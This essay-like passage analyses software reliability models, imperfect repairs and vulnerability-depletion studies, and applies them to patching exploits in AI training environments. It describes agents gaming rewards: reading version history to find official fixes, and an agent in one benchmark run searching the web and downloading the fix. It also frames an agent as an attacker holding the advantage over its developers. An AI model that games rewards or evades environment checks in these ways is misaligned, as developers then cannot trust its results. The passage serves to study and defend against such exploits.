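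Bishop and Bloomfield suggest a reason for this spread. To reach a fault, a program may have to take a particular branch at each of several decision points, so the chance of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of those branches. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, and found that the execution rates of its blocks of code were close to log-normally distributed. Exploits that take several steps may well behave similarly. An agent that has to make five choices, each with a probability of one in ten, will find the exploit once in 100,000 attempts, compared with once in ten for an exploit that takes one such choice.

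### A limit on the failure intensity

Some conclusions hold however the rates are distributed. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit in 1996 that needs only the number of faults and the testing time. A fault's expected contribution to the failure intensity after t hours is its rate multiplied by its chance of surviving that long:

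λe^(−λt).

This is small if λ is large, because testing has probably removed the fault, and also if λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. To find the worst case, differentiate with respect to λ:

e^(−λt)(1 − λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t.

Putting this value back in gives a contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so N faults can contribute at most

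N/(et).

For the program with 110 faults, the limit after 100 hours is 0.40 failures per hour, about 40 times the true intensity of 0.0099. After 10,000 hours, the limit is 0.0040 and the true intensity is 0.0037. The two are close at 10,000 hours because the 100 rare faults all have a rate of exactly 1/t, and they would be equal if all 110 faults did. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to be within a factor of ten of the true intensity for most realistic programs, because real fault rates are spread out. Their 2003 paper gives a tighter limit for log-normal rates, N/(√(2π)σt), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate. With σ = 3, this is a little more than a third of the general limit.

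They compared the general limit with an experiment in which three programs, with 31 different faults between them, went through random tests and repairs. Most waits for the next failure were longer than the minimum average wait that the limit implies. This is a favourable test because they already knew the number of faults and kept the distribution of inputs fixed.

The result supports convergence in the sense that repeated patching must eventually drive the attack success rate towards zero if an environment has a fixed, finite set of exploits and the search doesn't change. This limit doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the last exploit, and it can't be used to predict when they would.

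Using the limit requires an estimate of N from some other source. Software engineers can estimate N from the number of lines of code and the fault densities of earlier projects. Developers of training environments would need a similar estimate, perhaps from thorough audits of comparable environments. They would also have to allow for slow detection. If each fault causes d failures before anyone repairs it, the limit becomes Nd/(et), so if agents typically use each exploit 50 times before developers patch it, the limit is 50 times higher.

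The search must also stay the same. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several modes of use, each exposing different faults. When users switch to a new mode, the relevant testing time is zero, however long the program has run in other modes. The same would apply when an agent starts using a tool it had previously ignored.

### Why failure rates often fall as 1/t

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball independently reached a similar limit and argued that large programs stay close to it. Their proof borrows from thermodynamics, but a simpler argument also gives the result. If repairs are perfect and the search doesn't change, the expected intensity never rises, so it is now no higher than its average so far, which is the expected number of discoveries divided by t. Since there can be no more discoveries than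 faults, the intensity can't exceed N/t. This is looser than Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, but the bound based on discoveries can be used without knowing N. A team that has found 11 faults in 100 hours can take about 0.11 per hour as a rough ceiling, allowing for chance.

The intensity stays near a 1/t curve if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many faults between 0.001 and 0.01 per hour as between 0.01 and 0.1. The density of faults at rate λ is then k/λ for some constant k, and the intensity is

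∫λ(k/λ)e^(−λt)dλ = k/t.

Testing clears the bands in order. By the time one is cleared, most failures come from the next, where rates are ten times lower. The expected number of discoveries grows as k times the logarithm of t, which is the Musa–Okumoto pattern with k = 1/θ.

The upper limit follows from the assumptions, but the claim that large programs stay near it is empirical. Faults with equal rates would satisfy the same assumptions, and their failure intensity would eventually fall exponentially. Brady and colleagues base the claim on the known difficulty of debugging large systems and on Adams's data, in which the rates span several orders of magnitude. They read the data as showing a fault density close to 1/λ at lower rates and 1/λ^1.5 at higher ones. This evidence reasonably supports the claim for operating systems of the period. It is unknown whether training environments, which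 are often much smaller, have such an even spread of rates.

If the intensity is k/t, the average time between failures is t/k, so making a program ten times more reliable takes ten times as much testing in total. Miller reports Littlewood's observation that, in the data Musa and Okumoto used, the current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total testing time, which corresponds to a k of at least 100. If k is 100, reaching an average of 10,000 hours between failures would require a million hours of testing.

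The "Murphy's law" in the title is that debugging removes only as many faults as it must for the program to pass its tests. Faults outside what the tests cover remain. In the experience of Brady and colleagues, a second tester often finds important faults quite quickly in software that someone else has already tested.

Ross Anderson, one of the three, also concluded that many rare faults give an attacker a security advantage over a defender, because the attacker needs only one of them and the defender has to find that particular one first. In the example program, once the common faults are gone, an attacker who searches for 100 hours has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100 rare ones. If the defenders first search for 1,000 hours and repair everything they find, which is about ten faults, the attacker's chance is still 60 percent. An agent in training has much the same advantage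 over the developers who tested its environment beforehand, although they can keep patching the exploits they catch it using.

The advantage depends on there being many rare faults. With five instead of 100, the attacker's chance would be about 5 percent even without the defenders' work. The defenders' results would help them tell the two cases apart, because 1,000 hours of searching would find about ten of the 100 faults but probably none of the five. If a long search keeps finding different rare exploits, many more probably remain, even if each is very unlikely to turn up in any given attempt.

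## Repairs that introduce new faults

The curves and limits described so far assume that every repair works. The patching argument needs only the weaker assumption in its second premise, that patches add fewer exploits than they remove. A stock of faults, even a finite one, will shrink only if real repairs meet this standard.

An imperfect repair fails to remove its fault or introduces a new one. Suppose an agent earns its reward by reading the official fix in a repository's version history. The developers might disable the command that displays the history but leave the underlying files readable, so the fault survives. They might delete the history but overlook a copy of the fix in another folder, which leaves a close variant of the fault. Or they might introduce a new fault by adding a clean-up script that runs with administrator rights and that the agent can edit. A surviving fault is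 easy to recognise because the same failure comes back, but a variant or a new fault looks like a fresh discovery, so developers may not realise that an earlier repair was responsible.

### A model in which repairs can fail

Besides their better-known curve, Goel and Okumoto proposed an imperfect-debugging model. In *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi describe it as an extension of the Jelinski–Moranda model that adds a chance of imperfect repair.

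Suppose each repair succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the fault in place. With k faults left, failures still arrive at rate kφ, but successful repairs arrive at rate pkφ. The expected number of faults left after t hours is therefore

Ne^(−pφt).

If each repair succeeds with probability p, clearing a program of N faults takes an average of N/p repairs and 1/p times as long as with perfect repair. For the earlier program with 20 faults and φ = 0.01 per hour, p = 0.9 raises the average time from 360 hours to 400. With p = 0.5, it takes 720 hours and 40 repairs. The process still ends for any p above zero, because a failed repair leaves the program no worse than before. If repairs can create faults, the process is no longer guaranteed to end.

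### The threshold

Let r be the average number of faults that a repair leaves behind or creates. A fault that survives its repair counts as one, so in the imperfect-debugging model r = 1 − p. Each repair changes the number of faults by r − 1 on average.

Repairing the N original faults leaves rN more. Repairing those leaves r²N, and so on, so the expected total number of repairs is

N(1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r), if r is below 1.

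If a program starts with N faults and each repair introduces r new ones on average, with r below 1, removing them all takes an average of N/(1 − r) repairs. This is 1.25N when r = 0.2, 2N when r = 0.5 and 10N when r = 0.9. When r is close to 1, a small increase has a large effect, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the number of repairs.

If r is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value and the repairs may never end, though they can still end by chance. Suppose r = 1.1 and the number of faults each repair adds follows a Poisson distribution. A program with one fault then has an 82 percent chance of eventually becoming fault-free, but a program with 20 faults has only a 2 percent chance.

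Later generations of faults occur in practice. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which repairing a regression (a feature that used to work and has stopped working) introduces another regression.

The formula gives a number of repairs, and converting that to time requires another assumption. If new faults are as easy to find as old ones, and testing finds each fault at rate b, the number of remaining faults falls at rate b(1 − r) instead of b. If new faults are harder to find, the number falls even more slowly.

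Also, r does not measure how much harm the faults do. If every repair replaces a fault with another that is ten times rarer, r is 1 and the number of faults never falls, but each repair still removes 90 percent of what the original fault contributed to the failure intensity. The attack success rate in an environment could therefore fall while the number of exploits stays constant.

### Faults that arrive with new code

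Most programs also gain faults from new features. Let new code bring in faults at an average rate ν, let testing find each existing fault at rate b, and suppose for the moment that repairs are perfect. If n is the expected number of faults present, then

n′(t) = ν − bn.

The population stops changing when arrivals equal removals, which happens at n = ν/b. Discoveries then continue at rate bn = ν.

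If new faults arrive at ν = 2 per week and testers find each existing fault at a rate of b = 0.02 per week, the population settles at 100 faults. Testers then keep finding two faults a week, and each fault lasts 50 weeks on average. If b were 0.002, they would still find two a week, but the population would be 1,000. Testers can therefore use a steady stream of discoveries to estimate how fast faults arrive, but not how many are present. A short gap in discoveries means little, because about one week in seven would have none by chance.

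The number of faults moves towards this level whether it starts above or below it. A program that starts with 300 faults will have 200 left after about 35 weeks and 150 after about 69. A developer who sees only this early decline might reasonably fit one of the finite-fault curves and expect the count to fall to zero.

Suppose changes to the software add ν faults a week, each fault is discovered and repaired at a weekly rate b, and each repair introduces r new faults on average. The number of faults then settles at ν/(b(1 − r)) and discoveries at ν/(1 − r) a week. With ν = 2, b = 0.02 and r = 0.5, that is 200 faults and four discoveries a week, compared with 100 and two if repairs introduced no faults. In a training environment, ν is zero only if the developers freeze everything the agent can reach, because new tasks, tools and library versions can all bring new exploits.

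### How often repairs go wrong

One could measure r as the share of all repairs that fix faults introduced by earlier repairs. Of the N/(1 − r) repairs needed to clear a program, rN/(1 − r) fix such faults, so their share is r. The share is the same in the steady state with new code.

The best-known early evidence comes from OS/360, the operating system IBM built for its mainframes in the 1960s. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) tracked the system's size in modules, the number of modules developers handled for each release, and the time between releases. Individual releases varied a lot, but the averages showed clear trends. According to *Lehman and Belady*, a short summary of their work, the number of modules grew linearly with the release number, while the number affected by each release grew exponentially. A growing share of the effort went into repairing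 flaws that earlier fixes had introduced.

By the argument above, that growing share implies that r was rising. If r rises, a system can improve for years and later get worse, even if people work on it just as carefully. But module counts don't measure r directly, because developers also change modules to add features. Later studies of other systems have also given much weaker support to this pattern as a general law.

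Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. He based this on experience, not a study. If each bad fix adds one defect, his estimate implies an average of 1.25 to 2 repairs for every original fault. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower figure from Capers Jones, a researcher who collected data on software projects. He found that about 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20 percent in very complex and poorly structured applications.

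In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled repairs to bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. Depending on the system, at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the repairs were themselves wrong and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39 percent. The true rates are probably higher, since bad repairs that nobody had noticed would not be counted.

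These figures are all well below 1, so the second premise of the patching argument looks sound for conventional software repaired by people. Imperfect repair alone would add perhaps a quarter to the work, or double it on Brooks's most pessimistic estimate. If faults in such software never run out, the cause is more likely new code than bad repairs.

### Variants of patched vulnerabilities

The record is worse for vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Google's Project Zero security team tracks zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers use before the software's maker has a patch ready. Stone (2021) found in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities already made public. Stone (2022) classed at least nine of the 18 detected in the first half of 2022 as variants of vulnerabilities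 that developers had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021, according to SC Media's *2022 zero days dominated by old vulnerability variants* (2022). Google (2023) counted 17 variants among the 41 zero-days for all of 2022.

Stone's 2022 analysis also describes how the variants survived. In the Windows component win32k, developers had blocked the original attack's path without removing the underlying flaw, and attackers reached it by a different path. In other cases, a correct patch was later undone, so the original attack worked again.

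As an estimate of r, 17 out of 41 gives 0.41, which is probably too high for vulnerabilities in general. A published patch shows attackers where to look, so variants are likely to be over-represented among the vulnerabilities they exploit. Software makers patch far more vulnerabilities than attackers use, and most of those patches may leave no variant to exploit. Some variants were also in the program from the start, and one could count them as part of N instead of attributing them to the repair. An agent in training is in a similar position to an attacker who has read the patch if it already tends to use a particular exploit and a small change to that behaviour still earns the reward.

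### Repairs written by AI models

Developers increasingly use AI models to write repairs, and recent measurements of r for these repairs vary widely. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) covers only new vulnerabilities. On more than 20,000 reported issues from public code repositories, the language model Llama 3.3 70B introduced 185, nearly nine times as many as human developers did. That is fewer than one per hundred issues, but the study counted only vulnerabilities that at least two of three automatic scanners agreed on, and scanners miss many kinds of fault.

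Hard repairs go much worse. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, each of which needed changes in several places. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, write 540 patches each for every vulnerability. The models then graded the patches, with each also checking the other's work. After removing 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports these outcomes for the remaining 6,080:

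| Outcome | Share |
|---|---:|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that 49.3 percent of patches left the vulnerability open without adding another, 2.3 percent fixed it but added another, and 2.2 percent left it open and added another. Adding up the surviving and new vulnerabilities gives r of about 0.56, or 2.3 repairs per vulnerability if developers installed every patch without review. Counting each wrong change in behaviour as a fault raises r to about 0.76 and the number of repairs to about four. Most failures were surviving vulnerabilities, so better checks before installation could lower r considerably. The researchers picked these vulnerabilities because they were complex, and r would presumably be lower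 for routine ones.

The number of new faults per fault removed, r, can also exceed 1 when a model makes the repairs. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of correcting formal problem descriptions written by a model. On planning problems, a model reviewing its own work corrected 159 descriptions and broke 254 that had been right, so r was about 1.6. When a deterministic procedure diagnosed the errors instead, the repairs corrected 104 and broke 12, so r was about 0.12.

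False alarms explain much of this difference. A repair to something that already works can add a fault but can't remove one. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked models to fix bugs in short competition programs without giving them test results or a record of earlier edits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one change at a time, a step broke a correct program 29 percent of the time and repaired an incorrect one 6 percent of the time. If those rates held indefinitely, about one program in six would be correct at any moment. Many runs ended in cycles in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes.

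These were small models working without feedback, so the results are weak evidence about a careful team with good tests. They do show why the ratio can get worse as a program improves. When fewer real faults remain, a larger share of suspected faults will be false alarms unless diagnosis is very accurate.

### The outages of November 2026

During 2026, AI systems began finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations could repair them. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Microsoft fixed 622 vulnerabilities in its monthly release in July. At Jones's rate of 7 percent, those repairs would have introduced about 44 new defects.

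A series of large outages hit American organisations between 12 and 17 November, and many people blamed rushed patching. In the clearest case, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had three days of disruption on its internal classified network after staff patched vulnerabilities in PHP, a widely used programming language. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that the patching had caused some systems "to not come back up" as expected.

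The evidence that patching caused the other outages is much weaker. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine incidents from that week and found an explicit link to vulnerability patching only in the NSA's. The aviation regulator's network became overloaded, apparently after engineers installed a new router. At Workday, which runs payroll systems, services at a backup site wrote to live databases. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, but neither explanation rules patching in or out.

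Opinions differed on whether patching caused the outages. The experts in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought it was the likely cause. Vasant Dhar of New York University said in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained anything. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that the head of research at Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

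The NSA case confirms that a security repair can disable a working system, but estimating r would also require a count of similar patches that caused no trouble. The week's outages are poor evidence that the rate of bad repairs had risen, since several may have had nothing to do with repairs.

### What makes a repair go wrong

Whether a repair introduces a new fault depends largely on whether it addresses the cause of a failure or only the observed symptom. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP. The function range(), which builds a list of values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The cause was a faulty rule for deciding when to treat the endpoints as text, which the developers corrected. Another possible patch leaves the rule alone and raises an error just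 before the crash would occur. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the second also rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept.

Le and colleagues tested AI-written patches for 112 past bugs from 84 projects. They ran each patch against the input that had caused the crash and against tests that the project's developers had written for their own repair. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2 percent of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7 percent. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests, compared with 44 percent for the older Sonnet 4.0. A patch that fails the tests makes the program behave differently from what its developers intended, though it doesn't always leave a vulnerability.

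Showing a model a bug's symptom mainly helps it remove that symptom. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a readable program that triggered the crash for each of the 62 Go bugs, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent. The 1Password results also suggest that knowing the cause matters. Clean fixes made up 31 percent of patches when the models received only correct information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, and 15 percent when that information was wrong.

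The other major influence is how connected the code is. Suppose a repair affects several other parts of a program and has a 4 percent chance of breaking each one. With five such parts, r is 0.2, and with 25 it is 1, even though the developers are equally careful. Jones's higher rate for complex, poorly structured applications is consistent with this. Knowing the connections also helps. Yin and colleagues found that 27 percent of the incorrect repairs came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

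Both influences apply to training environments. In one of Le and colleagues' test runs, an agent searched the web for the bug it was supposed to repair and downloaded the official fix. Turning off the agent's search and page-reading tools blocks that route, but an agent with a command line can still download the fix directly. Both routes depend on network access, so cutting the environment off from the network blocks them both. However, this also affects everything else that uses the network, including an honest agent's attempt to install a library it needs, so the more thorough patch is more likely to make the verifier reject honest solutions.

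## Whether vulnerabilities run out in long-lived software

Most repairs to conventional software remove more faults than they add, so years of patching should leave a program with fewer faults. Vulnerabilities are a better test of this than ordinary bugs, because people search for them deliberately, much as an agent in training comes to search for exploits. In several large programs, vulnerabilities in old code have become rarer, but developers keep adding code, so the total has often not fallen.

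### Rescorla's test for depletion

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked in the mid-2000s whether finding and patching vulnerabilities depletes the supply. If it doesn't, he argued, publishing them may do more harm than good, because publication tells attackers about flaws they would probably never have found, and many users are slow to install patches. That worry matters less for a training environment, since its developers can patch every copy at once without telling anyone, but whether patching depletes the supply matters just as much there.

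Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities from May 2003. He took the programs with at least 20 entries and looked up when the earliest affected version of each was released. This left him with 1,391 vulnerabilities of known age. He assumed that patches never introduce new vulnerabilities, which makes depletion easier to find.

Rescorla first examined four operating systems separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities, and none showed a clear fall in discoveries. He could not fit an exponential curve to the Windows data. For the other three, the fitted half-life (the time for the discovery rate to halve) ranged from about 1.7 years for Red Hat to 8.4 years for Solaris, but the standard errors were 70 to 96 percent of the estimates, too large for the estimates to be reliable. He then grouped vulnerabilities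 by the year in which they entered the software. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

When he pooled all 1,391, discoveries did fall with age. The best exponential curve was

31.3e^(−t/48.6)

discoveries per month, where t is the vulnerability's age in months. Its half-life is 48.6 × ln 2, or about 34 months. The area under the curve gives a total of 1,521 vulnerabilities, so taken literally it means that researchers had already found 91 percent of them.

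Rescorla did not take the decline in the pooled data literally, because it would appear even without depletion. The data include only vulnerabilities found before the study ends, so recent software can contribute only those found early in its life. Suppose a company releases one program a year for ten years, and researchers find five vulnerabilities in each program every year. At the end of the tenth year, all ten programs have been through their first year, nine have been through their second, and only one has been through its tenth. The data then contain 50 vulnerabilities found in a program's first year, 45 found in its second, and so on down to five found in its tenth, a 90 percent decline even though the rate of discovery in each program is constant.

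He therefore treated the pooled curve as the most depletion the data could support, and concluded that the discovery rate might well be constant. That is a fair reading, but the separate records were too small to confirm it. If FreeBSD's discovery rate halved every five years, its 39 vulnerabilities would split about 22 to 17 between the two halves of its three-year record, and chance often produces a difference of that size.

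### Old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter repeated the test in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They reasoned that if vulnerabilities were not running out there, they were probably not running out in less careful projects either. Their data were also better because they traced each vulnerability through the source code to the release that introduced it, whereas Rescorla's index often omitted older affected versions.

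They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported from May 1998 to November 2005, a period that covered fifteen releases. They focused on the 87 that were already in the first release, version 2.3. Because all 87 could have been discovered at any point in the study, this approach avoids the bias in Rescorla's pooled curve.

Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was statistically significant in a trend test by the end of the sixth year, but it was slow. Half of the reported vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer if others were still hidden.

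The old vulnerabilities made up 62 percent of all those reported. In the fifteenth release, 61 percent of the lines had not changed since version 2.3. The unchanged share averaged about 74 percent over the fifteen releases, so the old code produced somewhat fewer reports than expected for its size.

Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven reliability growth models to the dates of the reports. Only the logarithmic Musa–Okumoto model passed their tests of fit and prediction. In that model, the rate of discovery fell from 0.051 vulnerabilities a day at the start (one every 20 days) to 0.024 a day at the end (one every 42 days). They used the model to estimate that 67.6 percent of the old vulnerabilities had been found.

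That percentage is hard to reconcile with the model. If 87 is 67.6 percent of the total, about 42 vulnerabilities remained. But the logarithmic curve has no finite total. Extending it from the two published rates predicts about 85 more discoveries over the next 14 years, by which time the rate would have halved again. The data support the fall in the rate well, but not the estimate of how many remained.

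Ozment had earlier fitted seven models to 54 months of reports on version 2.2. Three were acceptably accurate, and the logarithmic model, which predicted best, estimated that 58.4 percent of the vulnerabilities had been found. However, a trend test could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. The models also passed their tests only when he counted related vulnerabilities as one. Developers who count exploits in reinforcement-learning environments must also choose whether to group related ones, and that choice could determine whether a reliability model fits their data.

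### How new code keeps the total up

The OpenBSD data show old and new code moving in opposite directions. Ozment and Schechter list each vulnerability by the release that introduced it and the release that was current when developers fixed it. Releases came out about every six months, so the first seven and the last seven cover roughly equal periods:

| Release current at the time of the fix | Vulnerabilities from version 2.3 | Vulnerabilities from later code | Total |
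|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 | 60 |

Fixes to the original code fell by almost half, but the total fell by only 18 percent. Some of the rise in the middle column was inevitable, because there was no later code when the study began.

An example shows how far the two trends can diverge. Suppose developers introduce 20 vulnerabilities a year, and each lasts four years on average before someone finds and repairs it. The program then settles at the steady level described earlier, here 80 vulnerabilities with 20 discoveries a year. Of today's 80, about 29 remain after four years and about seven after ten. A researcher who follows only today's vulnerabilities therefore sees them disappear, even though total reports continue at 20 a year indefinitely.

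Similarly, if developers keep adding new environments, the first premise of the patching argument could hold for each frozen training environment but fail for the whole collection.

A longer record of OpenBSD is more encouraging. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extends the record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities. Of these, 114 were discovered after the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The rate of discovery eventually fell by more than half, from about 20 a year during that period to about eight a year afterwards.

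Shi and colleagues also studied 1,630 vulnerabilities in nine years of the Firefox web browser. For each release of both programs, they calculated the number of vulnerabilities per line of code, separately for code inherited from the previous release and for new code. This density mostly fell from one release to the next in inherited code. It went up and down without a clear trend in new code, and they concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

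Part of the fall in vulnerabilities in inherited code is probably an illusion, for the same reason as in Rescorla's pooled data. A quarter of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than three years before developers released a patch, and a tenth more than seven, so the latest releases almost certainly contained vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. The undercount affects the last few years most and is unlikely to explain a decline that lasted two decades.

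Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether vulnerability fixes become less frequent overall. Economic models of security usually assume diminishing returns, so that each further vulnerability takes more effort to find and fix than the last. They reasoned that fixes should then slow down. Their data were 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's programs (including Firefox), 66 for the Apache web server, and 21 for Tomcat, which runs web applications written in Java.

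The study found no convincing decline in the rate of fixes. Apache's rate had been roughly constant since 2007, and Tomcat's was rising. Mozilla's fell from about 1.4 fixes a day to less than 0.1, but its developers were moving to a new code repository at the time, and the study covered only the old one.

This evidence is weaker than the OpenBSD studies. Tomcat's security reports identified the relevant fixes only from 2008, so some of the rise may reflect better records. Neuhaus and Plattner also counted code changes rather than vulnerabilities, and almost every Tomcat vulnerability needed two changes because developers maintained more than one version. Even if the results are right, they don't contradict the decline in OpenBSD's old code, because the counts combine fixes to old and new code.

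The largest study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. It used the history of the repaired lines to estimate when each vulnerability entered the code. The estimates for single vulnerabilities are often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel in averages. The average lifetime was about four years, and project averages ranged from two years in Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, to nearly nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

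Vulnerability lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. This is weak evidence for the Jelinski–Moranda assumption that all faults are equally easy to find, because the data include only vulnerabilities that someone has found, and none can have lasted longer than its project has existed. Vulnerabilities that are very hard to find would be largely missing from the data.

The average age of a vulnerability when it was fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that this was because developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities. If they were, more of the vulnerabilities they fixed would be left over from the past, and the distribution of ages should change shape as young ones became a smaller share of the total. The distribution only stretched, which suggests that new vulnerabilities were still arriving while the code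 as a whole grew older.

Alexopoulos and colleagues did find signs of improvement in the oldest code. Vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code around them, and in some projects, including Chromium, the gap was widening. They think parts of the old code may have matured enough that few vulnerabilities are left. They doubt that the gap exists because people search old code less thoroughly, though this is possible.

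### Cutting the supply in Android

If new code keeps the total number of vulnerabilities up, a project should be able to lower that number by writing new code that contains fewer of them. Google has tried this with Android, its phone operating system, for one class of vulnerability.

A memory-safety vulnerability lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, for example past the end of a list. In the older languages C and C++, programmers must avoid such mistakes themselves. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of them automatically. Around 2019, the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, and left most of the existing code in place.

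The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google (2024) had projected 36 for 2024, after counting 27 by September. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent of all Android vulnerabilities between 2019 and 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that this share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

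Google attributes the decline to vulnerabilities decaying exponentially once new ones stop arriving. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about 14 percent of an initial stock would be left after five years, so 223 vulnerabilities a year would fall to about 30. With the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, they would fall to about 65. The projected 36 is close to the first estimate, even though Android's developers were still adding some C++ code. Google suggests that its other work to make the old code safer may have helped.

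A general drop in searching is unlikely to explain the fall in memory-safety vulnerabilities, because it should also have reduced the other kinds. The counts and shares imply that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 115 in 2024. Some researchers may have switched to these as memory-safety vulnerabilities became harder to find, but that would also be a sign of depletion.

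The estimate of how much safer the new code is depends on very little data. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which the team fixed before release. The historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. With only one case, the true rate for Rust could be several times higher. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to search it. Neither point comes close to explaining a difference of more than a thousandfold.

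Android is the clearest case here of a class of faults, memory errors, becoming rare in a program that is still growing. They became rare because the developers changed how they wrote new code. Google had previously repaired vulnerabilities one by one, added defences that made them harder to exploit, and used automated searches to find them, and it considers all of these insufficient. The equivalent for training environments would be a standard way of building them that rules out a class of exploit, for example by leaving the version history out of every new task. This works only for classes that the developers already understand, as programmers had known about memory errors for decades before Android changed languages.

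### What a count of reports measures

Nearly all of this evidence consists of vulnerability reports, and their number depends on how hard people look as well as on how many vulnerabilities there are. If patching halves the number of vulnerabilities while searching becomes twice as effective, reports stay constant and do not show the improvement. If the number of vulnerabilities stays the same but half the searchers stop looking, reports fall by half and the program appears to be getting safer.

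Rescorla recognised the problem, as did Ozment and Schechter, but they couldn't correct for it because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also the quantity he was trying to explain.

Researchers' attention may have affected how many vulnerabilities were reported in OpenBSD. The code added in version 2.4 had the highest density of reported vulnerabilities, 33 per million lines, compared with an average of 6.6 for all the code in the study. It included OpenSSL, which encrypts network connections, and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suggest that researchers were especially interested in code with a security function. If so, the high density does not mean that the code was badly written.

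Changes in search effort may also explain why vulnerability reports sometimes don't fall when little new code is being added. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) studied Debian, a widely used Linux-based collection of open-source software, and found no clear evidence that fixing bugs reduced the rate at which people identified new vulnerabilities. This was true even in Debian's "stable" releases, which receive mainly fixes, so new features can't be the main reason. Either so many vulnerabilities remained that the fixes made little difference, or the search was improving fast enough to offset them. Reports alone aren't enough to tell which. The surge in disclosures during 2026 also followed an improvement in the search, this time by AI systems, and doesn't mean that programmers had become more careless.

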